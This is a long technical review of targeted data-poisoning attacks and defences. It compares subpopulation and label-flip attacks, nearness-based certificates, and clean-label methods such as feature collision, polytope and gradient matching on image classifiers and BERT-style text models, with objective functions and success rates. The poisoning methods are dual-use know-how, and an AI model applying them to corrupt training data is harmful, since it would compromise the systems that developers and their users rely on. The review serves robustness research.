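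They also ran gradient matching with 500 poisoned images against 30 targets at once. The attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the targets when they were drawn at random from one class. When the targets came from a single cluster, it succeeded on 13.4%, and on 95.1% in the most successful case. The attack and the number of poisoned images were the same, so the difference came from the choice of targets.

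Jagielski and colleagues explain the vulnerability with a simplified learner that separately assigns each subpopulation its most common label. The attacker then needs only enough mislabelled examples to outnumber the correct ones in that subpopulation. If a training set of n examples contains k subpopulations, the smallest has at most n/k examples, so about n/k poisoned examples are enough. The rest of the training set offers no protection, however large it is. Real networks are less extreme, and accuracy on a cluster never fell to zero even with twice as much poison as clean data in it.

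### Comparing inputs and comparing models

Within one network, the inputs it classifies most reliably tend to be harder to poison. Gao and colleagues observed that, when different models are compared on the same inputs, the more accurate ones may be easier to poison. The two findings are compatible because the first compares inputs rather than models.

The least-squares formula f/h shows how both can be true at once. In the invented example below, the large classifier has more features than the small one, so every target has higher leverage. The extra features also help it classify the third digit correctly.

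| Target | Small: score f | Small: leverage h | Small: copies needed | Large: score f | Large: leverage h | Large: copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Slanted 7 | 0.6 | 0.015 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Odd 7 | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 5 |

In both classifiers, the ordinary 7 is the hardest to poison and the odd 7 the easiest. The large classifier gets all three digits right instead of two, yet it takes fewer copies to poison on average (25 instead of 80). Its predictions alone would suggest that well-classified inputs are safer. Comparing the two averages suggests that accuracy increases exposure, although the odd 7 is better protected in the more accurate classifier.

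Real models show a similar pattern. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a small and a large model on each of several tasks, using as many poisoned examples as there were clean examples in the targeted group. The tasks included classifying photographs of faces by gender (UTKFace) and film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB).

| Task | Clean accuracy, small | Clean accuracy, large | Damage, small (points) | Damage, large (points) |
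|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 86.3% | 32.7 | 61.6 |
| UTKFace | 84.6% | 96.3% | 13.2 | 38.5 |
| IMDB | 88.9% | 91.3% | 2.9 | 12.9 |

The damage is again the average for the five worst-hit clusters. In every task, the more accurate model lost much more. The differences in damage are larger than the differences in clean accuracy, so they are not due only to the more accurate model having more accuracy to lose. But accuracy and capacity rose together, as in the digit experiment. On UTKFace, training the small model changed only the last layer of a network, about 8,000 weights, while training the large one changed all 134 million.

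The clusters also differed between models, because the attacker built them from each model's own features. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large CIFAR-10 model with clusters from a different network, the damage fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points, which is less than the damage to the small model from its own clusters. The apparent gap between the models therefore depends heavily on which clusters the attacker picks.

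*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) used the same groups for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. It reports 1,626 poisoning experiments on Adult, CivilComments (online comments labelled toxic or not) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). When the attacker flipped the labels of two-thirds of a group's training examples, the largest models suffered 89% more damage than the smallest on Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA.

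These averages again hide differences between groups. Poisoning the 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists in CivilComments lowered accuracy on that group by 2 percentage points for BERT Tiny, the smallest of the language models, and by 82 for BERT Medium. On the 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, the models differed by at most 22 points. The models differed by about 2 points in the largest groups, and the attack hardly worked on any model in the smallest. After poisoning, DistilBERT, one of the larger models, was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups.

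Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups tended to suffer more damage, which seems to contradict the finding of Rose and colleagues that size has little effect, but the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues scaled the poison to the group, so the attacker flipped about 210 labels in the group of 314 comments and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541. A large group can therefore lose more accuracy simply because it receives more poison. Rose and colleagues instead measured how much poison each group required.

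For the comments about Buddhists, the choice of model made at least as much difference as the choice of target did for planes on ResNet-18. Exposure depends on the target and the model together, and whether the target matters more remains open. Testing this would require attacking the same targets with the same budget on many networks of different accuracy, then measuring how much of the variation is due to the target, the network, and particular combinations of the two.

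## Are simple classifiers safer on other datasets?

Nearest neighbours with K = 500 did well on MNIST, and a linear model's flat boundary can't easily bend around one odd example. If fitting the training data closely makes a model vulnerable to poisoning, both methods should be hard to poison on other datasets too. If data efficiency matters more, they should be hard to poison only on tasks that they learn from few examples. Researchers have measured the robustness of one method or the other on about 15 datasets, though with different attacks and definitions of robustness.

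### Certificates for nearest neighbours

Jia and colleagues use half of K-NN's vote margin as a certificate of robustness. They set K to 5,000 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times the largest K in the heuristic-attack comparison on MNIST. This raises the ceiling on robustness from about 250 changes to about 2,500. Comparing images by a summary of the edge directions in each part of the picture gave better certified accuracy than comparing raw pixels.

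They also certified radius nearest neighbours (rNN), which takes a vote among all the training examples within a fixed distance r of the target. They compared both methods with Deep Partition Aggregation and with bagging, an ensemble in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. When the attacker could change 1,000 (1.7%) of the MNIST training images, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Both neighbour methods also did better than the ensembles on CIFAR-10.

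To make the comparison fair, Jia and colleagues tuned the ensembles until their clean accuracy was similar to that of K-NN. On MNIST, they had to train each bagged model on only 20 images and split the data for Deep Partition Aggregation into 2,500 groups of 24. Few developers would choose such settings, so the clean accuracy of nearest neighbours with K = 5,000 was probably well below what is possible on MNIST. A smaller K or r gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell faster as poison was added.

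Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage. One is that a replaced training image changes at most one vote in K-NN. In Deep Partition Aggregation it can change two, because one group loses the old image and another receives the new one. With the same lead, K-NN therefore withstands about twice as many replacements. (As Wang and colleagues found, the edge summaries were also part of the advantage.)

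The other reason is that rNN allows joint certification, which covers several test inputs at once. Suppose rNN correctly classifies one image as a 7 and another as a 4, the correct label leads the label 9 by five votes in each case, and the attacker may replace three training examples. Adding three 9s close to both images reduces each lead to two. If a tie counts as a success, overturning both predictions also requires removing two 7s near the first image and two 4s near the second. That is four removals, and three replacements allow only three. The attacker can therefore overturn either prediction but not both, so joint certification counts one of the two as safe.

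This argument works only if the two predictions differ, because removing a single 7 could weaken the predictions for two images that are both classified as 7s. It also fails for K-NN, where each added example pushes an existing neighbour out of the vote, so one addition can take a correct vote away from both images even if no example is removed.

With 1,000 MNIST images changed, joint certification raised rNN's certified accuracy by 15.1%. But in targeted poisoning, each target has its own attack, and joint certification doesn't make any single prediction harder to overturn. If these figures are percentage points, rNN without joint certification would lead bagging by about 8 points and Deep Partition Aggregation by about 26.

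Better features helped more: using features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, raised the certified accuracy of K-NN on CIFAR-10 by 43.0% against an attacker who could change 500 training images. K was still 5,000 and each image still had one vote, so the gain came from finding neighbours that more often shared the target's label. This fits the view that data efficiency protects a prediction from poisoning. The result assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP, which is why Jia and colleagues avoided pre-trained features in their main experiments.

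### When poison can change K

All these certificates assume a fixed K, but developers usually choose K by cross-validation on the data that the attacker may have poisoned. Li and colleagues therefore call Jia and colleagues' approach unsound for K-NN as people normally use it. They distinguish direct influence, in which poisoned examples vote, from indirect influence, in which poisoned examples change K, the number of neighbours that vote.

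For example, suppose a target's five nearest neighbours are all 7s and the next six are all 1s. With K = 5, the vote for 7 is unanimous, and the certificate covers two changes. With K = 11, the 1s win six votes to five. Suppose also that K = 5 misclassifies 1,700 training images in cross-validation and K = 11 misclassifies 1,701. Adding two images that K = 5 gets wrong and K = 11 gets right gives K = 11 the lower cross-validation error, so K = 11 is chosen. The target's predicted label then changes from 7 to 1, even if both images are far from it. A developer can prevent this by fixing K before looking at the data.

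Cross-validation can also make K-NN fragile on clean data, because it picks the K with the fewest errors, and on MNIST that K is likely to be small.

To certify a prediction, Li and colleagues have to show that removing up to n suspect training examples would not change it. Testing every possible removal is impractical, since choosing K just once takes about 30 minutes on MNIST. Their tool therefore begins with a quick check that avoids choosing K at all:

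1. For each candidate K, find the K + n nearest neighbours and their labels.
2. Take away n votes from the leading label and check that it still leads.
3. Check that every candidate K gives the same label.

If a prediction passes, neither direct nor indirect influence can change it. If it fails, the tool computes the minimum number of the target's neighbours that a successful removal must include, and searches only removals that include at least that many. It also updates the cross-validation errors after each removal instead of recomputing them.

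The tool settled at least 93% of test cases on each of six datasets. Iris contains flower measurements, and HAR contains readings from smartphone motion sensors.

| Dataset | Training examples | Possible poison (n) | Certified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
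| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

On MNIST, the quick check alone certified the 75%. Those predictions stay the same for every candidate K, up to 6,000, even after the leading label loses 180 votes. At this budget, poisoning therefore cannot change most MNIST predictions by altering the choice of K.

Results are much worse on other datasets. K-NN is robust on twice as many inputs in MNIST as in CIFAR-10, even though both have ten classes and the attacker controls about 0.3% of each. In the Letter dataset, the attacker can change almost every prediction. This may be partly because Letter has 26 classes with about 730 examples each, so 190 removals could delete a quarter of a class.

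A falsified prediction is not evidence of an attack. It means that the developer can't rule out that poison produced the prediction.

### The fewest label flips for a linear classifier

Linear classifiers have no simple formula for robustness like the vote margin. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* studies two-class tasks in which an attacker can only flip labels. It defines robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every altered training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

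Each flat boundary that puts the target on the side the attacker wants also puts some number of training examples on the wrong side, judged by their original labels. The robustness is the smallest such number.

Finding the smallest poisoning attack is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed attack, but no known method quickly finds the smallest one in every case. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line.

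The proof turns the network into a training set. Each point becomes an example labelled −1, with a 1 in its own feature and zeros elsewhere. Each line becomes an example labelled +1, with 1s in the features of its two endpoints and in one extra feature. The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

The weight on the extra feature must then be negative. A line can keep its label of +1 only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to flip that endpoint's label to +1. Flipping the line's label instead never reduces the number of flips, because flipping one endpoint works just as well. The attacker can therefore minimize the number of flips by flipping the smallest set of points that touches every line.

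(The printed argument works only for classifiers without an offset. With an offset of −3 and every weight equal to 2, the target gets the label −1 without any flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled +1 closes the gap.)

Because the exact number is hard to find, the researchers compute two bounds. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into groups, find the exact number for each group and add up the results. A boundary that fits all the altered labels also fits the ones in each group, so the sum can't exceed the exact number for the whole set. But it can be far too low, because each group may use a different boundary. On Fashion-MNIST, where the task is to tell pullovers from shirts, they used at least 20 groups. Even with 20, each group has only 540 images with 784 pixels each, and a linear classifier can fit almost any labels on so few images. The average lower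 bound was less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets.

For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the attacker's label until the copies outnumber the training examples, then train an ordinary linear classifier. The bound is the number of original examples it misclassifies, because flipping those labels produces a training set that this classifier fits perfectly. The copies are only for finding the boundary and are not part of the attack.

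### What an average robustness of 3% means

The 15 datasets come from ten sources, because five text collections appear in two versions, one with simple word features and one with features from the language model BERT. The table shows seven of the datasets. The last column shows how often, on average, a classifier trained on the flipped labels gave the target the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Average upper bound (flips) | Share of training labels | Success after retraining |
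|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essays (BERT) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews (words) | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The researchers report that average robustness can be as low as 3% of the training labels, which on the census data means about 2,500 altered records. This figure is an average of upper bounds. On the handwritten digits, the average is even lower, at 0.8%.

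In one example from those digits, the target is a handwritten 0. If the attacker relabels two training images of 0s as 4s, some linear classifier fits all the labels and classifies the target as a 4. But training may produce a different one. On this dataset, retraining on the flipped labels gave the target the attacker's label only 17% of the time on average. Across the five datasets where the average upper bound was about 4% or less, this rate ranged from 17% to 55%.

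The definition can also make an attack look harder than it is, because a trained classifier doesn't have to fit every label. The earlier relabelling method, which attacks one particular model, also found an attack for every film review in the test set. It needed 67 flips on average instead of 1,758, and the retrained model gave the attacker's label 61% of the time. A developer who relied on the 25% figure would greatly overestimate the safety of such a model.

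Many of the flips counted may have little to do with the target. If no linear classifier fits the clean labels, the attacker has to flip every label that the chosen boundary gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without an attack. The upper bound averaged 1,758 for the film reviews, with a standard deviation of only 24, and 351 for the essays, with a standard deviation of 12. Nearly all the flips in these cases probably reflect how poorly a linear classifier fits the dataset.

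This definition makes a dataset look fragile if a linear classifier fits it almost perfectly, as with 0s and 4s, and robust if it is noisy. Any link between accuracy and exposure in these figures therefore comes partly from the definition.

It may also explain why, surprisingly, average robustness fell on 13 of the 15 datasets and rose on only two after the researchers cleaned the labels with a nearest-neighbour method. They suggest that their measure of robustness may not match the way neighbouring examples are labelled. Cleaned labels may also be easier for a linear classifier to fit, which leaves fewer for the attacker to flip.

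### Regularisation across linear and non-linear models

Regularisation makes a model simpler without changing its type, so it offers a more controlled test. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear support vector machine and one with curved boundaries. Their attack was indiscriminate rather than targeted.

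The main task was to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. The attacker repeatedly adjusted the pixels of each poison image in the direction that most increased the retrained classifier's error on a separate set of images. The weakly regularised version of every method was more vulnerable. In a second task, with 300 photographs of faces, the difference was statistically significant for three of the four methods but not for logistic regression.

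Demontis and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the classifier responds to small changes in the poison. In a support vector machine, for example, the response is proportional to the weight that training gives the poisoned example, and this weight is larger when regularisation is weak.

The matching evasion experiments used settings that gave the simple and complex versions similar clean accuracy. The poisoning experiments used slightly different settings. If accuracy was similar there too, they compare models of similar accuracy but different capacity, which the MNIST comparison did not do, and the results suggest that capacity causes the vulnerability to poisoning.

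Comparing different methods suggests the opposite. Random forests were quite robust, and so were neural networks when the poison came from an attack on a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit odd-looking poison without changing how they classify other images. This agrees with the leverage calculation for poison that is not a copy of the target.

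These forests and networks may look safer than they are, because the researchers had no way to attack them directly and instead used poison designed for other classifiers. Demontis and colleagues also caution that their measures of complexity only allow comparisons between classifiers that use the same learning method.

Their result on regularisation seems to conflict with the MNIST test in which an L2 penalty did not protect a perceptron. The two experiments differed in several ways:

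| | Demontis and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Raise the error on all inputs | Change one prediction |
| Poison | Optimised images | Copies of the target |
| Clean training images | 500 | 60,000 |
| Largest share of poison | 20% | About 0.17% |
| Models attacked directly | Linear models and support vector machines | Two-layer perceptron |
| Regularisation | Strengths 10 to 10,000 times apart | No penalty or a weight of 0.0005 |

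The most important difference is probably the kind of poison. An optimised image does damage only if training on it changes predictions for other images, and strong regularisation limits that effect. A copy of the target does damage if the model fits the copy, and the leverage calculation showed that a mild penalty may do little to prevent that.

The strength of the regularisation penalty could also explain the disagreement. Demontis and colleagues compared very different strengths, but the perceptron was trained with only one mild penalty. Adding copies of a target to the training data of their simple and complex classifiers would show whether a strong penalty also protects a single prediction.

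### Which simple models resist

The evidence of resistance is strongest for K-NN, but only with a large K and features that place images of the same class close together. On MNIST, K = 500 protected most digits against 100 replacements and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Withstanding 1,000 changes required K = 5,000 or rNN with a wide radius, which probably reduced accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, good protection depended on features learned from other data.

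The evidence for linear models is much weaker. Strong regularisation protected their overall accuracy in telling 8s from 9s, but no experiment here shows that it protects a chosen target. The results on film reviews suggest that relabelling about 1% of the training data can often change a linear model's prediction, so a simple model can be easy to poison.

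## Do more accurate networks fall more easily to clean-label poisons?

In the MNIST comparison, the attacker inserted mislabelled copies of the target, and a network failed as soon as it fitted them. A clean-label attacker can't insert mislabelled copies and has to change the target's prediction by altering other images. The leverage calculation suggested that very flexible networks might resist clean-label poisons, because they can fit an odd image without much change to their predictions on other images.

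Most clean-label attacks on single targets use feature collision, a polytope or gradient matching. The attacker usually takes base images from the class they want the model to assign to the target and changes their pixels slightly. Many experiments limit the change to any pixel to ε on a scale from 0 to 255, often with ε = 8 or 16.

### Feature collision

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploit the fact that two images can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features. To get a fish t classified as a dog, they start from a photograph b of a dog and search for the poison image p that minimises

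‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f(p) stands for the features of p. The first term pulls these features towards those of the fish, the second keeps the picture close to the original dog, and β sets the balance. A person who labels the result will call it a dog.

When the developer trains only a new last layer on frozen features, feature collision is almost the same as the attack with copies, because in feature space the poison is a copy of the target with the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large network trained on ImageNet, using 900 dog and 900 fish images for training. Clean accuracy was 99.5%. They attacked each of the 1,099 test images separately with one poison image, and every attack succeeded.

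The last layer had 2,048 weights and 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label. In the least-squares calculation, a target with new features therefore has infinite leverage, and one copy is enough to flip it. With ten times as many training images and the same features, the average leverage would be about 0.11, and an attacker would need nine copies to flip a target with a clean score of 1. Accuracy could hardly rise above 99.5%, so the extra protection would come almost entirely from having more data per weight.

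The attack is much harder when the developer trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poisoned frog image on a small version of AlexNet with a clean accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10. Training changed the network's early layers until the poison's features lay among those of the other frogs, while the target stayed among the planes. The last layer's decision boundary hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average in the frozen network. The network's flexibility protected the target, as the leverage calculation suggested.

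To overcome this, the researchers used 50 different base images and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the poison from the target. About 60% of attacks that aimed to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded, as did 53% of those that aimed to make it classify a randomly chosen plane as a frog.

### Polytope attacks

Feature collision requires a good guess at the features the developer's network will use. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to be more likely to carry over to an unknown network. It places several poison images around the target in feature space instead of putting each one on top of it.

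Suppose the target's features are the average of those of two poison images labelled "dog". A linear classifier that fits both labels might give them scores of 0.4 and 0.2 for "dog", where any positive score means a dog. The target's score is then 0.3, the average of the two, so the classifier must call it a dog as well. The same holds for any weighted average with weights c_j that are not negative and add up to 1. All such averages together fill a shape with flat sides and the poison images at its corners, which is why Zhu and colleagues call this the convex polytope attack. The attacker chooses the poison images p_j and the weights to minimise

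‖f(t) − Σ c_j f(p_j)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

and adds up this quantity over several substitute networks. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned and no access to the developer's network.

The guarantee applies only if the classifier assigns every poison image its training label, so the attack relies on the classifier fitting its training data closely. A classifier that misclassifies one poison image could still classify the target correctly.

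Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the search can stop once the target is just inside the polytope. A small difference between the substitute networks and the real one can then leave the target outside. They fixed all k weights at 1/k, which pushes the target towards the centre. This raised the success rate by 7.44% on average for frozen features, and by 26.75% when the developer also retrained the early layers.

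Fixing the weights also makes the attack 11 to 12 times faster. The older version took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poison images with 18 substitute networks. Xu and colleagues left the older version out of their experiments because one attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for bullseye polytope.

### Gradient matching

When a developer trains a network from random starting weights, the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) therefore base their attack on how training changes the weights. At every training step, a mislabelled copy of the target would push the weights in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely. In gradient matching, the attacker looks for correctly labelled images that push the weights in the same direction.

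Let g_t be the gradient of the error on the target when it carries the attacker's label, and let g_p be the sum of the gradients on the poison images with their own labels. The attacker computes both on a network trained on clean data and adjusts the poison pixels to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The cosine distance between the two gradients is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues take 250 optimization steps from each of eight random starts and keep the best set of images. If there were no limit on changes to the pixels, the ideal poison would be the target itself, so the attack is in effect a disguised version of the copies used on MNIST.

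They also prove when ordinary training will serve the attacker. Let g be the gradient on the whole poisoned training set, γ the angle between g and g_t, and L a bound on how quickly g_t changes as the weights change. A training step of size α makes the attacker's label more likely if

α < cos γ · ‖g_t‖ / (L‖g‖)

(The printed theorem inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof has it as given here.) The angle must stay below 90 degrees throughout training, although the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights. In a ResNet-18 that Geiping and colleagues tracked, the average alignment stayed positive to the end of training on poisoned data but not on clean data.

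The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision and the polytope attacks usually work on the features just before the last one. Geiping and colleagues compared the three approaches on networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, ten targets and eight networks per target:

| What the attacker matches | Six-layer convolutional network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
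|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Average features (bullseye) | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Features (collision) | 52.50% | 1.25% |

The two attacks on features almost never worked on the deeper network, while gradient matching worked about equally well on both networks. Part of this difference may come from the limit on pixel changes, which was twice as high for the smaller network.

### Clean accuracy and attack success

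The table below lists clean accuracy and attack success. The first two rows come from Shafahi and colleagues, and the row with ε = 16 comes from Geiping and colleagues. The others come from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which reruns published attacks under common conditions, mostly with 100 randomly chosen targets. All rows except the first use CIFAR-10. Augmentation here means random crops and flips of the training images.

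| Network and training | Attack | Poison images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, frozen | Feature collision | 1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet, all layers retrained | Feature collision | 50 | 74.5% | 53–60% |
| Small AlexNet, all layers retrained | Feature collision | 50 | 74.0% | 92% |
| Same, with augmentation | Feature collision | 50 | 85.9% | 51% |
| ResNet-18, all layers retrained | Feature collision | 50 | 87.1% | 4% |
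| ResNet-18, frozen | Convex polytope | 5 | 87.1% | 88% |
| Same, with augmentation | Convex polytope | 5 | 95.0% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, frozen after training on CIFAR-100 | Bullseye polytope | 25 | 80.4% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | Bullseye polytope | 500 | 95.0% | 3% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch, ε = 16 | Gradient matching | 500 | 92.2% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch, ε = 8 | Gradient matching | 500 | 95.0% | 45% |
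| MobileNetV2, from scratch, ε = 8 | Gradient matching | 500 | 93.4% | 25% |

Accuracy shows no consistent relation to vulnerability to clean-label poisons. The most accurate classifier misclassified every target, but it had only two classes to separate and used frozen features that the attacker knew. Against ResNet-18 networks with 95.0% accuracy, attacks succeeded 3% to 45% of the time, depending on the attack and how the networks were trained.

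In the pairs of rows that compare one design with and without augmentation, the more accurate network was poisoned less often, which contradicts the MNIST result. AlexNet gained about 12 points of accuracy, and feature collision succeeded far less often. ResNet-18 gained about 8 points, and convex polytope's success rate dropped from 88% to 12% (19% in the paper's main text). The more accurate networks also used a different training algorithm. With augmentation and the original algorithm, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%.

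Accuracy may not have been what protected the networks, because the attackers had made their poison without allowing for the crops and flips. Geiping and colleagues isolated this effect on ResNet-18. Gradient matching always succeeded when neither side used augmentation, and succeeded 32.5% of the time when only the developer did. Success rose to 91.25% once the attacker also applied random crops and flips while making the poison, so most of the protection had come from the attacker's failure to adapt.

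The last two rows of the table fit the MNIST claim. ResNet-18 is more accurate than MobileNetV2, and gradient matching succeeded more often on it. The attack succeeded 8% of the time on a third network, VGG11, which also fits the pattern. The benchmark omits VGG11's clean accuracy on the full CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was the least accurate of the three, at 67.9% compared with 71.8% for MobileNetV2 and 74.4% for ResNet-18.

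However, the attacker had made all the poison on a ResNet-18, so the order may simply reflect how closely each network resembles the one the attacker used. Geiping and colleagues tested this by making the poison on two networks of each design at once:

| Network attacked | Poison made on one ResNet-18 | Poison made on all three designs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45% | 49% |
| MobileNetV2 | 36% | 38% |
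| VGG11 | 8% | 35% |

They report a 36% success rate for MobileNetV2, compared with 25% in the benchmark for the same attack. Most of VGG11's apparent safety disappeared. ResNet-18 still had the highest success rate, but with 100 trials per network, the 14-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The networks fall in the order that the MNIST claim predicts, but the evidence for that order is weak.

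Within a single network, classes that are classified less accurately tend to be easier to poison, which is consistent with the earlier results on individual targets. Xu and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 classified only 82.66% of cats correctly, and that gradient matching succeeded on 92% to 99% of cats on average, depending on the wrong label the attacker wanted.

### Frozen features, dataset size and unknown networks

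*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* also defines a standard test, with ε = 8 and randomly chosen targets and classes. In one version, the developer trains a new last layer on frozen features from other data. In the other, the developer trains the whole network from scratch. The attacker always has one network to work with, which may or may not be the one the developer uses. These were the success rates:

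| Attack | CIFAR-10: frozen, known | CIFAR-10: frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: frozen, known | TinyImageNet: frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

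(Elsewhere the paper gives 16% and 24% for the first two entries in the first column.)

Bullseye polytope was by far the best attack on known frozen features, but it almost never worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. In the same setting on TinyImageNet, it seems to have done better than gradient matching. That test had only 25 trials, so each success rate has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

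Frozen features also make it hard to tell how accuracy itself affects vulnerability to poisoning. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 reached 59.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 80.4% with features learned from CIFAR-100. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded against the pretrained network 85% of the time. Nobody ran the attack on the network trained from scratch, so its vulnerability is unknown.

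Good features do not necessarily make a classifier easy to poison. K-NN did well on CLIP features, and its certificates also cover clean-label attacks. Unlike a vote among neighbours, a linear last layer can adjust its weights until it fits every poison image. The vulnerability of frozen features may therefore come largely from the classifier that developers put on top of them.

Dataset size even changes which attack works better. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 500 images to 50,000 while keeping the poisoned share at 1% and each attack in roughly its original setup. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

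The number of poison images matters separately from their share of the data. With the training set fixed at 2,500 images, increasing the poison images from 25 to 250 raised the success rate of feature collision from 22% to 93%, but that of convex polytope only from 33% to 49%.

Percentages of the whole training set also don't show how much of one class the attacker controls, which matters because the base images all come from a single class. On CIFAR-10, 500 poison images are 1% of the data but 10% of that class. On TinyImageNet, the benchmark allows 250 images, which is 0.25% of the data but half of a class. Comparing results on the two datasets is therefore partly a comparison of how much of the class is poisoned. Geiping and colleagues reached 80% success on ResNet-18 by poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet, which is also about half of an average class because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

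Controlling so much of a class may be difficult in practice. The benchmark's researchers searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them.

Attacks usually succeed much less often when the attacker does not know the developer's network. In the original setups, convex polytope's success rate fell from 88% on the ResNet-18 used to make the poison to 16% on a MobileNetV2, and feature collision's fell from 92% on AlexNet to 4% on ResNet-18. But feature collision's success rate was also only 4% in the benchmark's separate test on ResNet-18 victims, so the attacker's ignorance alone can't explain the low rate.

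Making poison on several network designs at once recovers much of the lost success. In the standard CIFAR-10 test with 250 poison images, it raised the success rate of feature collision on unknown networks from 17% to 69%. Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network they did not know. They uploaded an ImageNet training set with 0.1% of the images poisoned, using ε = 32 and a ResNet-18 as the substitute. The target received the attacker's label in one of five training runs.

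The attacker also needs to know the exact target image. Flipping it horizontally before the test cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7% and of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. Aghakhani and colleagues made the poison with several photographs of the same object, which raised the success rate on new photographs of that object to 49.56%.

### Why rankings from separate papers are unreliable

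Two of the AlexNet rows in the earlier table show that attack success can vary widely on the same network design. Both experiments used feature collision with 50 poison images on the same small AlexNet, and clean accuracy differed by only half a point. Shafahi and colleagues got 53% of randomly chosen planes classified as frogs. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports 80% success for planes and frogs, and 92% for randomly chosen classes. In that paper's experiment, the developer retrained the network for 20 epochs instead of 10 and with a learning rate about eight times higher, which may explain some of the gap.

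That gap of 27 points is nearly twice the difference between ResNet-18 and VGG11 when the attacker prepared for both. If one paper had tested only ResNet-18 and another only VGG11, we couldn't tell from their success rates which network was easier to poison. The same problem arises if we try to extend the MNIST ranking with results from different papers. A low success rate can mean that the network is robust, that the attacker prepared for a different one, or that the experimenter chose a small ε.

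### Network width and model size

Geiping and colleagues ran a fairer test by varying the width of ResNet-18, which is the number of filters in its layers, and making new poison for each version. Gradient matching worked better on wider networks, and the researchers suggest that the attack can use their greater capacity to find weaknesses. This test is the closest clean-label parallel to the claim about MNIST, because it changes capacity without changing the general design.

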